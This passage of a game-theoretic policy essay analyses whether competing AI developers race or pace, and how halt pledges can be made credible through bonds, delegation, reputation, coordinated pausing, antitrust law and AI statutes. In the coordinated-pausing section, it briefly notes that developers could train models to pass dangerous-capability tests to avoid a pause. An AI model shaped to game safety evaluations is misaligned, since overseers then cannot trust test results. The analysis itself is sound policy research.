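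Read this way, the cutoffs also show how much danger profit-seeking firms would tolerate. Suppose that racing together makes their profits grow faster than pacing would by 0.2 a year. They will prefer racing until the effective hazard reaches 0.2 a year, which is about an 18 per cent chance of disaster every year. Below that level they race for ever, and because the hazard never goes away, disaster is eventually certain. In the model, firms can therefore end up completely safe when the danger is severe, but not when it is mild. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses.

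Faster safety research helps the firms hold back. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would be the only one of the two equilibria left at the hazard of 0.3 that produced racing in the table. If g fell to 0.25, the lower cutoff would be 0.75, and the firms would race at a hazard of 0.7. Patience also helps, but only when the hazard grows with distance from the line, since the worst danger then lies some way ahead. If the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, however, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research advances the line at almost full speed, because racing firms then pull away from it so slowly that they stay fairly safe for a long time.

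The result for a hazard of 1.2 depends on a position that two racing firms never reach. If the firms are level and one always races, the other loses profit by slowing down and avoids no danger, because its rival's capability then sets the hazard. Mutual racing from a level start is therefore a Nash equilibrium at any hazard. But if one firm were already ahead and at the danger threshold, it could keep the frontier safe by pacing until the other caught up. If the rival never caught up, pacing would be worth 1/3 to the leader, against 0.313 for racing. Even a short spell of pacing before it resumed racing would therefore be an improvement, so the strategy of racing at every point in the game fails the stricter test.

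### Leads and overshoots

A leader who slows down lets its rival catch up, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the leader expects the rival to do next. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the rising hazard described earlier, whose effective level is 0.9. One firm stands on the line with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while its rival races, the rival draws level after a fifth of a period. By their formulas, racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing is worth 0.370 if both firms then pace, but only 0.340 if the rival goes on racing and the leader has to join in.

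A large lead can make the leader unwilling to wait, because the wait would be longer and the lead it gave up would be worth more. At a constant hazard of 0.7, a leader on the line will wait for a rival less than about 0.098 behind, but will race for ever if its lead is bigger, even under the pacing profile. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the line waits however far behind the rival is. Followers have a reason to hurry in either case, because a leader is more inclined to stop when the gap is small.

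The distance above the line matters as well. Suppose the firms are level but have overshot the line by a distance D. The line needs D/g periods to catch up, and during all that time they bear the hazard without the growth that racing would bring. At a constant hazard of 0.7, pausing and then pacing is worth about

0.270 + 0.130 × exp(−7.4D).

Racing is worth 0.370 at every distance D, while pausing is better only when D is below about 0.035. The line catches up with an overshoot of that size in 0.07 of a period. At a distance of 0.1, pausing is worth 0.332, so the firms keep racing. Raising the hazard to 1.2 raises the limit to about 0.093 but does not remove it.

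In the first example of a company without rivals, greater danger at the threshold made stopping more attractive, because stopping removed the danger. In this model, stopping removes the danger only after a wait, and when the wait is too long, the firms prefer to take their profits while they last. Two firms that would keep a promise to halt at the threshold may therefore break a promise to halt later, when the danger is greater. *Racing to Ruin* is more favourable to late halts because its danger disappears as soon as both firms have stopped.

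When the hazard rises with distance above the line, a leader slightly above it may do best by racing a little further before it pauses. Its rival is racing too, so its lead stays the same, but its profit keeps growing while the hazard is still low. It then waits for the line and its rival to catch up. An outside observer would see the firm speed up just before a halt that it intended to make.

### Equilibria in which the past counts

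Firms can remember what their rivals did. When strategies can depend on the whole history, the game has many more subgame-perfect equilibria, and the second theorem sets limits on all of them.

Its first part concerns low danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), then two firms that start level on the line race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. No threats or rewards can make them do anything else, because each firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does, and no other course of events gives the two firms as much in total.

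With α = 2 and β = 1, the second condition requires r plus the hazard to exceed 5. In the worked example, r is 3 and the hazard is 0.3, so the sum is only 3.3. Permanent pacing is still impossible there because either firm would do better by racing, but the theorem does not rule out more complicated forms of restraint. It would rule them out if the firms' discount rate, r, were 4.8, which would raise the sum to 5.1.

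The second part puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster by a given date. A firm can always pause, and its rival then has reason to be cautious, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too. That caution benefits the pausing firm, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum profit that each firm must get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. If disaster were too likely, the firms' average profits would fall below that minimum. The proof requires r to exceed α and g to exceed one half, so it does not quite cover the worked example. The limit is useful only when pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does. Otherwise it is no lower than the risk of disaster in an outright race.

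Memory does not always make the firms safer. When α is larger than the sum of r and the hazard, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that both firms prefer to pacing, in which one races while the other waits and then they switch. If r were 1.2 and the hazard 0.7, pacing would be worth 1.43 to each firm and taking turns more than 5. But taking turns begins with one firm racing past the safety line, so two firms free to agree on any arrangement might choose one more dangerous than pacing.

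### A punishment both firms would want to cancel

The simplest strategy that uses memory is the grim trigger, under which both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and both race for ever after any departure, however small. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing from a level start on the line is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every level the firms will pass through. The grim trigger then sustains it. The result covers a wide range of profit formulas, including some under which the relative value of pacing and racing changes as the firms advance. If racing would become better at some later level, a plan to pace for ever would not be subgame perfect today.

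At a hazard of 0.7, under the trigger, a firm that sees its rival race will race too, so no lead opens up. The firm that broke the agreement gets 0.370 instead of 0.400. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will race forever, so neither firm can gain by calling off the punishment on its own. It is also the harshest believable threat, since each firm can always secure the value of racing.

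The trigger does not work outside the middle range of hazard. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing at every point to pacing, so the threat to race does not deter them. At 1.2, the threat is not credible, because a firm that was ahead would want to slow down.

Subgame perfection requires only that neither firm would gain by deviating while the other sticks to its plan. The two might still agree to abandon the plan together. After a breach they can talk, and both would be better off pacing than racing. If they expect to forgive each other, the threat to race after a breach isn't credible, so it won't deter one.

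Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for this in 1989. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all be better off switching from the part of it they are following to another part. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare the problem to a parent telling a child that one lie will mean never being believed again. Once the child lies, the parent doesn't want to carry out the threat, because both would be worse off if they never communicated again.

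Grim trigger fails the test in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because both players would rather return to cooperation than carry out the punishment. A different punishment can still sustain cooperation. In the earlier version of the game, players get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under the new punishment, the offender holds back for one round while the victim races, and then both hold back again. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts over. The victim gets 4 during the punishment, so it does not want to cancel it. The offender accepts the punishment if the discount factor δ is at least two thirds. Grim trigger requires a δ of only one half, so players must be more patient for the agreement to withstand renegotiation.

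Changing the punishment does not always preserve the best outcome. Kivinen and Kuzmics study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with different interests. By threatening to ignore the expert forever after one lie, the decision-maker can get the benefit of completely honest advice. If the two can renegotiate, the decision-maker can't get close to that result and has to compromise on how it uses the advice. A regulator that relied on a developer's own reports of danger could face the same difficulty.

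Farrell and Maskin's test is for games that look the same after a breach as before it. In the race, the frontier has moved in the meantime, so the fair comparison is between the courses still open to the firms. Suppose that at a hazard of 0.7 one firm breaks the agreement and the other responds at once, so the two race on level terms. At first, both would rather pause and go back to pacing, which is worth nearly 0.400, than keep racing as punishment, which is worth 0.370. The grim trigger therefore fails. But the firms must make peace quickly, because after 0.07 of a period they have overshot the line by 0.035, and from then on both prefer racing to a long and dangerous wait.

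Forgiveness does not make the breach profitable, however. If the firms race for 0.05 of a period and then pause until the line catches up, each gets about 0.377, less than the 0.400 it would get if neither had raced. The rival responds immediately, so the offender gains no lead, and the added hazard leaves both firms worse off. This is why the pacing profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium without any grim trigger. Under that profile, level firms always take the better of the two courses, returning to the line after a small overshoot and racing only after a large one, so they have no agreed punishment to cancel.

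Under the pacing profile, both firms could gain by renegotiating when one has a large lead. At a hazard of 0.7, if the leader is on the line and its lead is above 0.098, both firms race forever and each gets 0.370 times its own present profit. If both instead advanced at the speed of the line, keeping the gap constant, each would get 0.400 times its present profit. They could support that arrangement with a grim trigger, but the follower would have to accept second place permanently.

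A penance might also work in this game. The firm that broke the agreement would stand still while its rival advanced along the line, and then both would pace with the rival ahead. If the firms were level on the line at a hazard of 0.7, the offender would accept a standstill of up to about 0.086 of a period rather than race forever. The rival would gain a lead and have no reason to cancel the punishment. This is not a full renegotiation-proof equilibrium, because it does not specify what happens if the offender refuses to stand still.

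### Two firms, a known line and free restarts

All these results are for two firms. A single firm that refuses to pace sets the hazard for everybody, so each additional firm must also pace. If each firm independently had a 95 per cent chance of pacing, two firms would both pace about 90 per cent of the time, but ten would all pace only about 60 per cent. A more fragmented industry is also more dangerous in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

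The same model does offer some support for the idea that restraint spreads. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports the researchers' finding that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm needs no such commitment because its rival can watch it and respond.

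Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety line is, and that staying on it is perfectly safe. If the firms had misjudged the line, pacing would carry some hazard μ. Pacing would then be worth 1/(2.5 + μ) in the worked example, and it would beat racing only if the hazard of racing exceeded 0.5 + μ. At a racing hazard of 0.7, a μ of just over 0.2 would make both firms prefer to race. Only the extra hazard of racing restrains them, so a firm that thinks disaster is likely whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

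The model assumes that safety progress costs the firms nothing and moves at a rate they can't change. In reality, developers do much of the safety research themselves, and each might prefer to let the other pay for it. Slower safety progress would raise both cutoffs, and two firms that would have paced could race instead.

Being able to restart without loss lets a firm try slowing down at little risk, because it can return to full speed immediately if its rival does not follow. It also makes the grim trigger possible, since a firm that had stopped for good could not punish anybody. A real pause might be harder to reverse if staff and customers left in the meantime. The firm that paused first would then lose something it couldn't recover by restarting, and its threat to resume would be less credible.

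Finally, the disaster must hurt the firms. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) analyses two firms that choose when to release a product whose harm falls on society and does not reduce their profits. Waiting makes the product better and safer, but the first firm to release it gets the larger share of the market. With one set of values for Qi's formulas (quality approaching its maximum at rate 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a market split 60 to 40), a monopolist would wait 2.4 periods and the first of two rivals only about 0.7. Qi argues that voluntary commitments could still sustain a delay as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that everyone can see the commitments and detect departures from them. Because the danger itself gives these firms no reason to wait, only the threat of a rival's response would keep them to the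 delay.

### Which equilibrium the firms would play

When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, the model does not determine whether the firms will race or pace. Both would prefer that they both pace, but each is right to race if it is sure that the other will. This is the stag hunt that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes, extended over time. A firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down, because a rival committed to racing will overtake it.

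A firm may need little confidence that its rival will pace before pacing is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where the leader has a lead of 0.1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival paces after drawing level and 0.340 if the rival races on, while racing at once is worth 0.345. Pacing is therefore the better choice if the leader thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above about 17 per cent. At a constant hazard of 0.7, the same lead is slightly too large for pacing to be the better choice, and the leader would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace. The leader's beliefs about its rival affect its choice only when the lead is modest and the danger considerable.

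Firms may not reach the pacing equilibrium even if both would be better off there. Firms that have been racing for years have evidence that their rivals race, but no evidence that those rivals would stop. They may also disagree about the size of the hazard. If one firm puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, the first does not want to pace at all, and the second should race if it knows this.

A public pledge can help here even if no penalty backs it. In the original example, the company profited from being believed and kept that profit when it broke its word, so others had good reason to ignore its pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm level with its rival gains nothing by falsely promising to pace, because the rival sees it speed up and matches it. A firm that intends to race therefore has no motive to lie about it, so when a firm says it will pace if its rival does, the rival has reason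 to believe it. This holds only while each firm can see the other's speed at once, since a detection lag could let a false promise give the firm that made it a head start.

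## The case for making the promise costly or impossible to break

A bare announcement can be enough when two firms watch each other closely and fear the same disaster. Otherwise, the pledger has to change what it will face at the threshold. Schelling described several ways to do this: giving up the option of going on, handing the decision to somebody else, staking money, and staking a reputation. In the opening example, the company has already gained 35 from being believed when it reaches the threshold, where it gets another 40 by halting or 70 by going on. The devices change these last two payoffs or who compares them.

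### Giving up the choice, or giving it away

An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, even if its commander later wants to. A company could similarly bind itself by training its models only on rented computers and irrevocably instructing the owner to cut it off at the threshold. The company can then no longer collect the 70. Other people can believe the pledge without knowing anything about the company's character, and the company collects 75 in all.

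The drawback is that the company stays bound even if the danger turns out to be small. Going on is worth 94 when the chance of disaster is 2 per cent instead of 10. Let z be the chance that tests at the threshold will show the lower risk. An unbound company that nobody trusts expects 70(1 − z) + 94z. This exceeds the 75 it would expect if bound when z is above about 21 per cent, so a company that thinks z is higher than that will refuse to bind itself.

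Delegation leaves the option to continue open but gives the decision to someone else. Schelling's example is motor insurance. A private citizen who threatens to sue over an accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to be believed in the next case. A company could likewise give the decision to halt to a safety board whose members dread a disaster more than the shareholders do. If the board counts a disaster as a loss of D and otherwise shares the company's values, continuing is worth 90 − 0.1D to it. It will halt if D is above 500, two and a half times the company's own loss. The economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly argued in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

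But the company would gain 30 at the threshold by replacing the board with a more relaxed one. Delegation helps only if the company can't dismiss the board, or if doing so is slow or expensive.

### How large a bond has to be

A bond is money that the pledger deposits with a third party and forfeits if it breaks the pledge. If B is the size of the bond and p the chance that somebody detects the breach and collects, the expected penalty is pB. It must exceed 30, as before, so if p is 50 per cent, the bond must exceed 60. If the company expects a rival to go on regardless, the expected penalty must exceed 40.5 and the bond 81.

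Money in a deposit earns less than it would in the business. That loss has to stay below 5, which is the company's whole gain from a credible pledge.

| Chance of detection | The bond must exceed | Highest tolerable cost of tying up the money |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 16.7% of the bond |
| 50% | 60 | 8.3% |
| 25% | 120 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 300 | 1.7% |

A company that did halt may also lose its bond by mistake, perhaps because an inspector misreads the evidence. Let f be the chance of this. Halting is then worth 40 − fB, and the bond works only if (p − f)B is above 30. With p at 50 per cent and f at 10, the bond must exceed 75. An honest company then expects to lose at least 7.5 by mistake, which is more than the 5 it stood to gain, so it will not post the bond. In this example, a company will post a large enough bond only if f is less than one seventh of p, so the quality of verification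 is as important as the size of the bond.

An advantage of a bond over a burned bridge is that the pledger can buy its way out. With a bond of 80 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected forfeit is 40. At a 10 per cent danger, going on is worth 70 − 40 = 30, less than halting, so the company halts. At 2 per cent, going on is worth 94 − 40 = 54, so the company goes on and risks the forfeit. It switches at a danger of about 7 per cent. The bond therefore works as an escape clause without anyone having to decide in advance which new facts would justify release.

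The money should be held by somebody who wants the company to halt, or by somebody with no power to cancel the commitment. Schelling's house buyer risked the seller paying the third party to cancel the bet. Here, the company itself would want to pay for the cancellation once it reached the threshold. It could offer the holder 10 to release it, and a holder who cares only about money would accept, since the holder collects nothing if the company halts.

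### Reputation and the last town

A company that breaks its promise may lose the benefit of being trusted later, and the prospect of this loss can deter it as a bond would, without requiring a deposit. Whether the loss is large enough depends on how much longer the company would benefit from being trusted. Selten posed this problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978).

A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open its own shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it opens, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both nothing. The chain would like to promise a price war against anyone who opens.

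In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share and the competitor will open. The nineteenth competitor knows that a price war couldn't keep the twentieth out, so it opens too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain shares everywhere and gets 40. If it could frighten off the first seventeen competitors and then share with the last three, it would get 91. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction, but admitted that as the chain, he would fight early entrants and expect it to work.

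Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, offered an explanation in 1982. Suppose the competitors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain's owner is someone who always fights. If an ordinary owner shares a market even once, they learn that he is ordinary, and all of them open from then on. He therefore fights in the early towns to keep them unsure, and they stay out because they expect him to fight.

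With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it puts the chance of a price war above one half. In the last town only a born fighter would fight, so the competitor there stays out only if it puts the chance that the owner is a born fighter above one half. In the town before, a chance of one quarter is enough, because an ordinary owner would sometimes fight there too. The required chance halves with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 1 in 128, so a 1 per cent chance is enough to keep the first fourteen competitors out, and the threat begins to fail only in the last six towns.

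The same four economists applied the idea to promises in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). If there is a small chance that one player always answers cooperation with cooperation, two self-interested players will cooperate until near the end. The number of rounds in which either cheats has an upper limit that depends on the size of that chance but not on the length of the game.

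A company that faces a series of thresholds is in a similar position. Suppose there are two like the one in the opening example, and others will trust the company at the second only if it halts at the first. If it breaks its promise at the first, it gets 105 and then, without trust, 70, for a total of 175. If it halts at the first and breaks its promise at the second, it gets 75 and then 105, for a total of 180. So even an unscrupulous company halts at the first threshold, though it goes on at the second. If it isn't sure that a second threshold will come, it halts at the first only if it thinks the chance of a second is above six in seven.

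Reputation is therefore weakest at the most dangerous threshold, because a decisive lead or a disaster may leave no later round. A good record at earlier thresholds does not establish that a developer will halt at that one either. A born fighter and an ordinary owner would behave identically in the first fourteen towns, so competitors in the fifteenth still think there is a 1 per cent chance that they face a born fighter. Likewise, if a developer has halted several times when it had little to lose by halting, an unscrupulous developer would have done the same.

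Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones. Two people who have each agreed to give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they give a little at a time, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum. A halt pledge could likewise use many small thresholds. Cheating at the last threshold would not jeopardize any later cooperation, so this works only if the last step is worth little by itself, which would not be true of a step that brought a decisive lead.

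### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a state that feared this might attack first. The promise is about using a capability rather than halting its development, but it raises a similar problem of the last move, because the United States would have to keep it at a time when nobody could punish a breach.

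They distinguish costly signals, which use some kind of cost to reveal or change what the pledger wants to do, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. The costs come in four kinds. In terms of the company at its threshold, they work as follows:

| Kind of cost | When the pledger pays | Effect on the choice at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Later, and only after a breach | Going on becomes less attractive |
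| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | None |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, but the pledger recovers it by keeping the promise | Going on becomes less attractive |

Sunk and instalment costs can help only by showing whether the pledger is sincere. They don't do that in the opening example, because a company gains 35 from being believed whether or not it intends to keep its pledge, so it would pay up to 35 to appear sincere in either case. Patell and Guest think the problem is worse for states, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack.

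Costs that depend on conduct are subject to what is called the power shift problem. A sum large enough to matter today may be trivial to a pledger that has since become far richer or stronger. In the example of the company's bond, if success turns out to be worth 1,000 instead of 100, going on is worth 880, and the bond must exceed 1,680 instead of 60. Reputation has a type shift problem as well. In the reputation models, a player's character stays the same throughout, but governments change their personnel, and people who acquire overwhelming power may change their aims.

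Patell and Guest's most developed suggestion is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit by breaking its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. American users could keep using the chips remotely, so the chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A sufficiently powerful state might take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its adversary.

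Making a promise impossible to break avoids the question of how severe the penalty for breaking it must be. One version is an AI system that cannot help to attack another country, or that reliably refuses to. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to verify that there was no second, secret system. Even a system that looked harmless might contribute to research that produced new weapons, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Hardware that enforces limits on what its owner can run might take several years to develop. A halt that could not be broken would have fewer of these problems, because it needs to stop the work and does not depend on how a finished system behaves, but work could still continue secretly elsewhere.

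Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which other states doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that it would abuse it. A signal then only has to lower an adversary's estimate of the risk below the point at which it would attack. Similarly, if outsiders already think that a company will probably keep its pledge to halt, a modest bond may be enough to make them trust it.

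### When more than one party can bind itself

A company with a rival can make its promise to halt too binding. In the race between two companies described earlier, each gets 40 if both halt and 29.5 if both go on. If only one halts, it gets −11 and the other gets 70. If one company irrevocably promises to halt whatever happens, its rival will go on, and the company that promised will get −11 instead of the 29.5 it would have got without the promise.

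A conditional promise works much better. Suppose the company binds itself to halt if its rival halts and to go on otherwise. The rival can no longer get 70 and must choose between halting for 40 and going on for 29.5, so it halts, although nothing binds it. This works only if the company can see whether the rival has halted and would notice if it restarted.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) generalises this to two players who can each make binding promises that depend on the other's promise. With a rich enough set of such promises, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. The players can therefore sustain a joint halt, but it is not guaranteed. They could also both continue, since neither gains by offering a conditional halt to a rival that has bound itself to race.

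Binding promises can also do harm when each company gains by making one first. Suppose two companies racing together would face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, because haste makes both careless, while one going on alone would still face 10 per cent. Racing together is worth −72.5 to each, so a company sure that its rival will go on prefers to halt and accept −11. The first to make an irrevocable promise to go on gets 70, because its rival then halts. Both therefore have reason to hurry to make that promise, and if they make it at the same moment, they race together. This is the position of Schelling's driver who threatens to bump any car that doesn't give way.

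A promise among many parties can be written to take effect only once enough of them have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, entered into force only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had ratified it, so no early signatory had to bear its obligations alone.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies conditional promises of this kind between competitors who may also refuse to make any. In its model, two developers race for a large prize over about a hundred rounds. A developer that takes precautions pays for them and works at speed 1, while one that skips them works at a higher speed s. With probability r, a disaster occurs and a developer that skipped precautions loses all its winnings.

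Two careless developers share the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Carelessness is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − r) is above 1. A single careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize, so carelessness spreads at higher levels of risk too, up to r = 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, the model has three ranges:

- Below a risk of about 33 per cent, carelessness is better for both developers and is also what they choose.
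- Between 33 and 78 per cent, both would be better off taking precautions, but carelessness spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, developers take precautions without any help.

Only the middle range needs a remedy. Punishing all carelessness would work there, but it would also discourage risks that developers are right to take in the lowest range, and early in the life of a technology nobody knows which range they are in. In the model's alternative, two developers can promise each other to take precautions, and the penalty applies only to a developer that promises and then cheats. It reduces the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Either the injured partner imposes the penalty, which also reduces its own speed, or an outside institution does.

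Han and colleagues simulated a population of a hundred developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. At low risk, developers who work at full speed and refuse to promise take over. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers promise, keep their word, punish cheats, and skip precautions when dealing with anyone who refuses to promise. Skipping precautions in those cases makes refusing unprofitable, because a developer that refuses has no careful partner to exploit. At high risk, developers take precautions without promising. Some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them.

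The sanction works in this model partly because the partner sees the cheating in the next round, while most of the race is still to come and a slower cheater can still lose. A breach at a final threshold leaves no time for the sanction to work. The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If it also included the harm a disaster could do to everyone else, fewer of the risks in the lowest range would be worth taking, and freedom to refuse the promise would be less attractive.

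### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a set of conditional promises for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Each model is first tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The developer that found the problem then investigates it and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models meet a safety standard, which might be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

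The scheme has four versions, which differ in what holds developers to it:

| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law and a regulator | The regulator |

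Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor in the near term and a legal requirement eventually. They point out that courts can seldom force a company to perform a contract, so a developer could break a pausing agreement and pay the penalty. The bond calculation therefore applies. They suggest tying penalties to revenue, which would also reduce the power shift problem. Companies providing computing power could cut off a developer that ignored a pause, which would come closer to removing the option to break the agreement.

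A rule that makes every company pause when one company's test shows danger is also open to abuse. A leader might falsely report a danger to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. To avoid a pause, developers could train their models to pass the tests. An independent auditor makes these abuses harder, but it would need secret tests and extensive access.

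### The antitrust obstacle

American law may treat a pausing agreement as a conspiracy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a formal pausing agreement risks being condemned in this way, because the parties promise each other not to develop or release products. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. A decision that each company makes alone raises little concern.

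The notification, verification and penalties for defection that make a pledge credible are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists, so companies take on more legal risk as they bind themselves more firmly. A safety motive may not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's claim that competitive bidding by engineers would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this, given the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages.

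In the two-company example, a joint halt is worth 40 to each company and a race is worth 29.5. If halting together carried an expected legal cost above 10.5 for each company, both would prefer to race, even if they trusted each other completely.

The risk became concrete in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had formed an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal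 agreement*). In November, a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action over the companies' collaboration (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared the combination would protect the leading firms from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist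 saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with rivals.

Several present and former officials think existing law already permits real cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats but doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are the subjects of a halt pledge. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the existing statutory safe harbours, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports a more optimistic view from David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and count as lawful restraints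 ancillary to a legitimate purpose.

Most of the experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026 and in August withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Companies that relied on such a letter would be trusting a promise that the government is free to revoke. A letter also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

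### What the statutes enforce

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. No company would have to fear halting while competitors covered by the same law continued. Existing statutes only require developers to publish their own safety rules and, in some cases, to follow them.

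California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

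The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not make every published promise binding. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories adopt a safety framework and undertake to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under that framework. The European Commission can fine a developer that infringes the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. If a developer under scrutiny offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, so a voluntary halt pledge would become enforceable.

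Suppose that continuing is worth 100 million more to a developer than halting, in dollars or euros, and that the authorities detect and punish half of all breaches. By the bond calculation, the penalty must then exceed 200 million to deter a breach. California would have to find more than two hundred separate violations to impose a penalty that large, while the European maximum reaches it for a company with a turnover of about 6.7 billion euros.

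The California law also lets developers change their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to reach its threshold can therefore raise the threshold beforehand. If it then follows the new framework, and that framework still covers everything the statute requires, it will owe no penalty for a broken promise.

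## The case that a rational agent keeps its resolution

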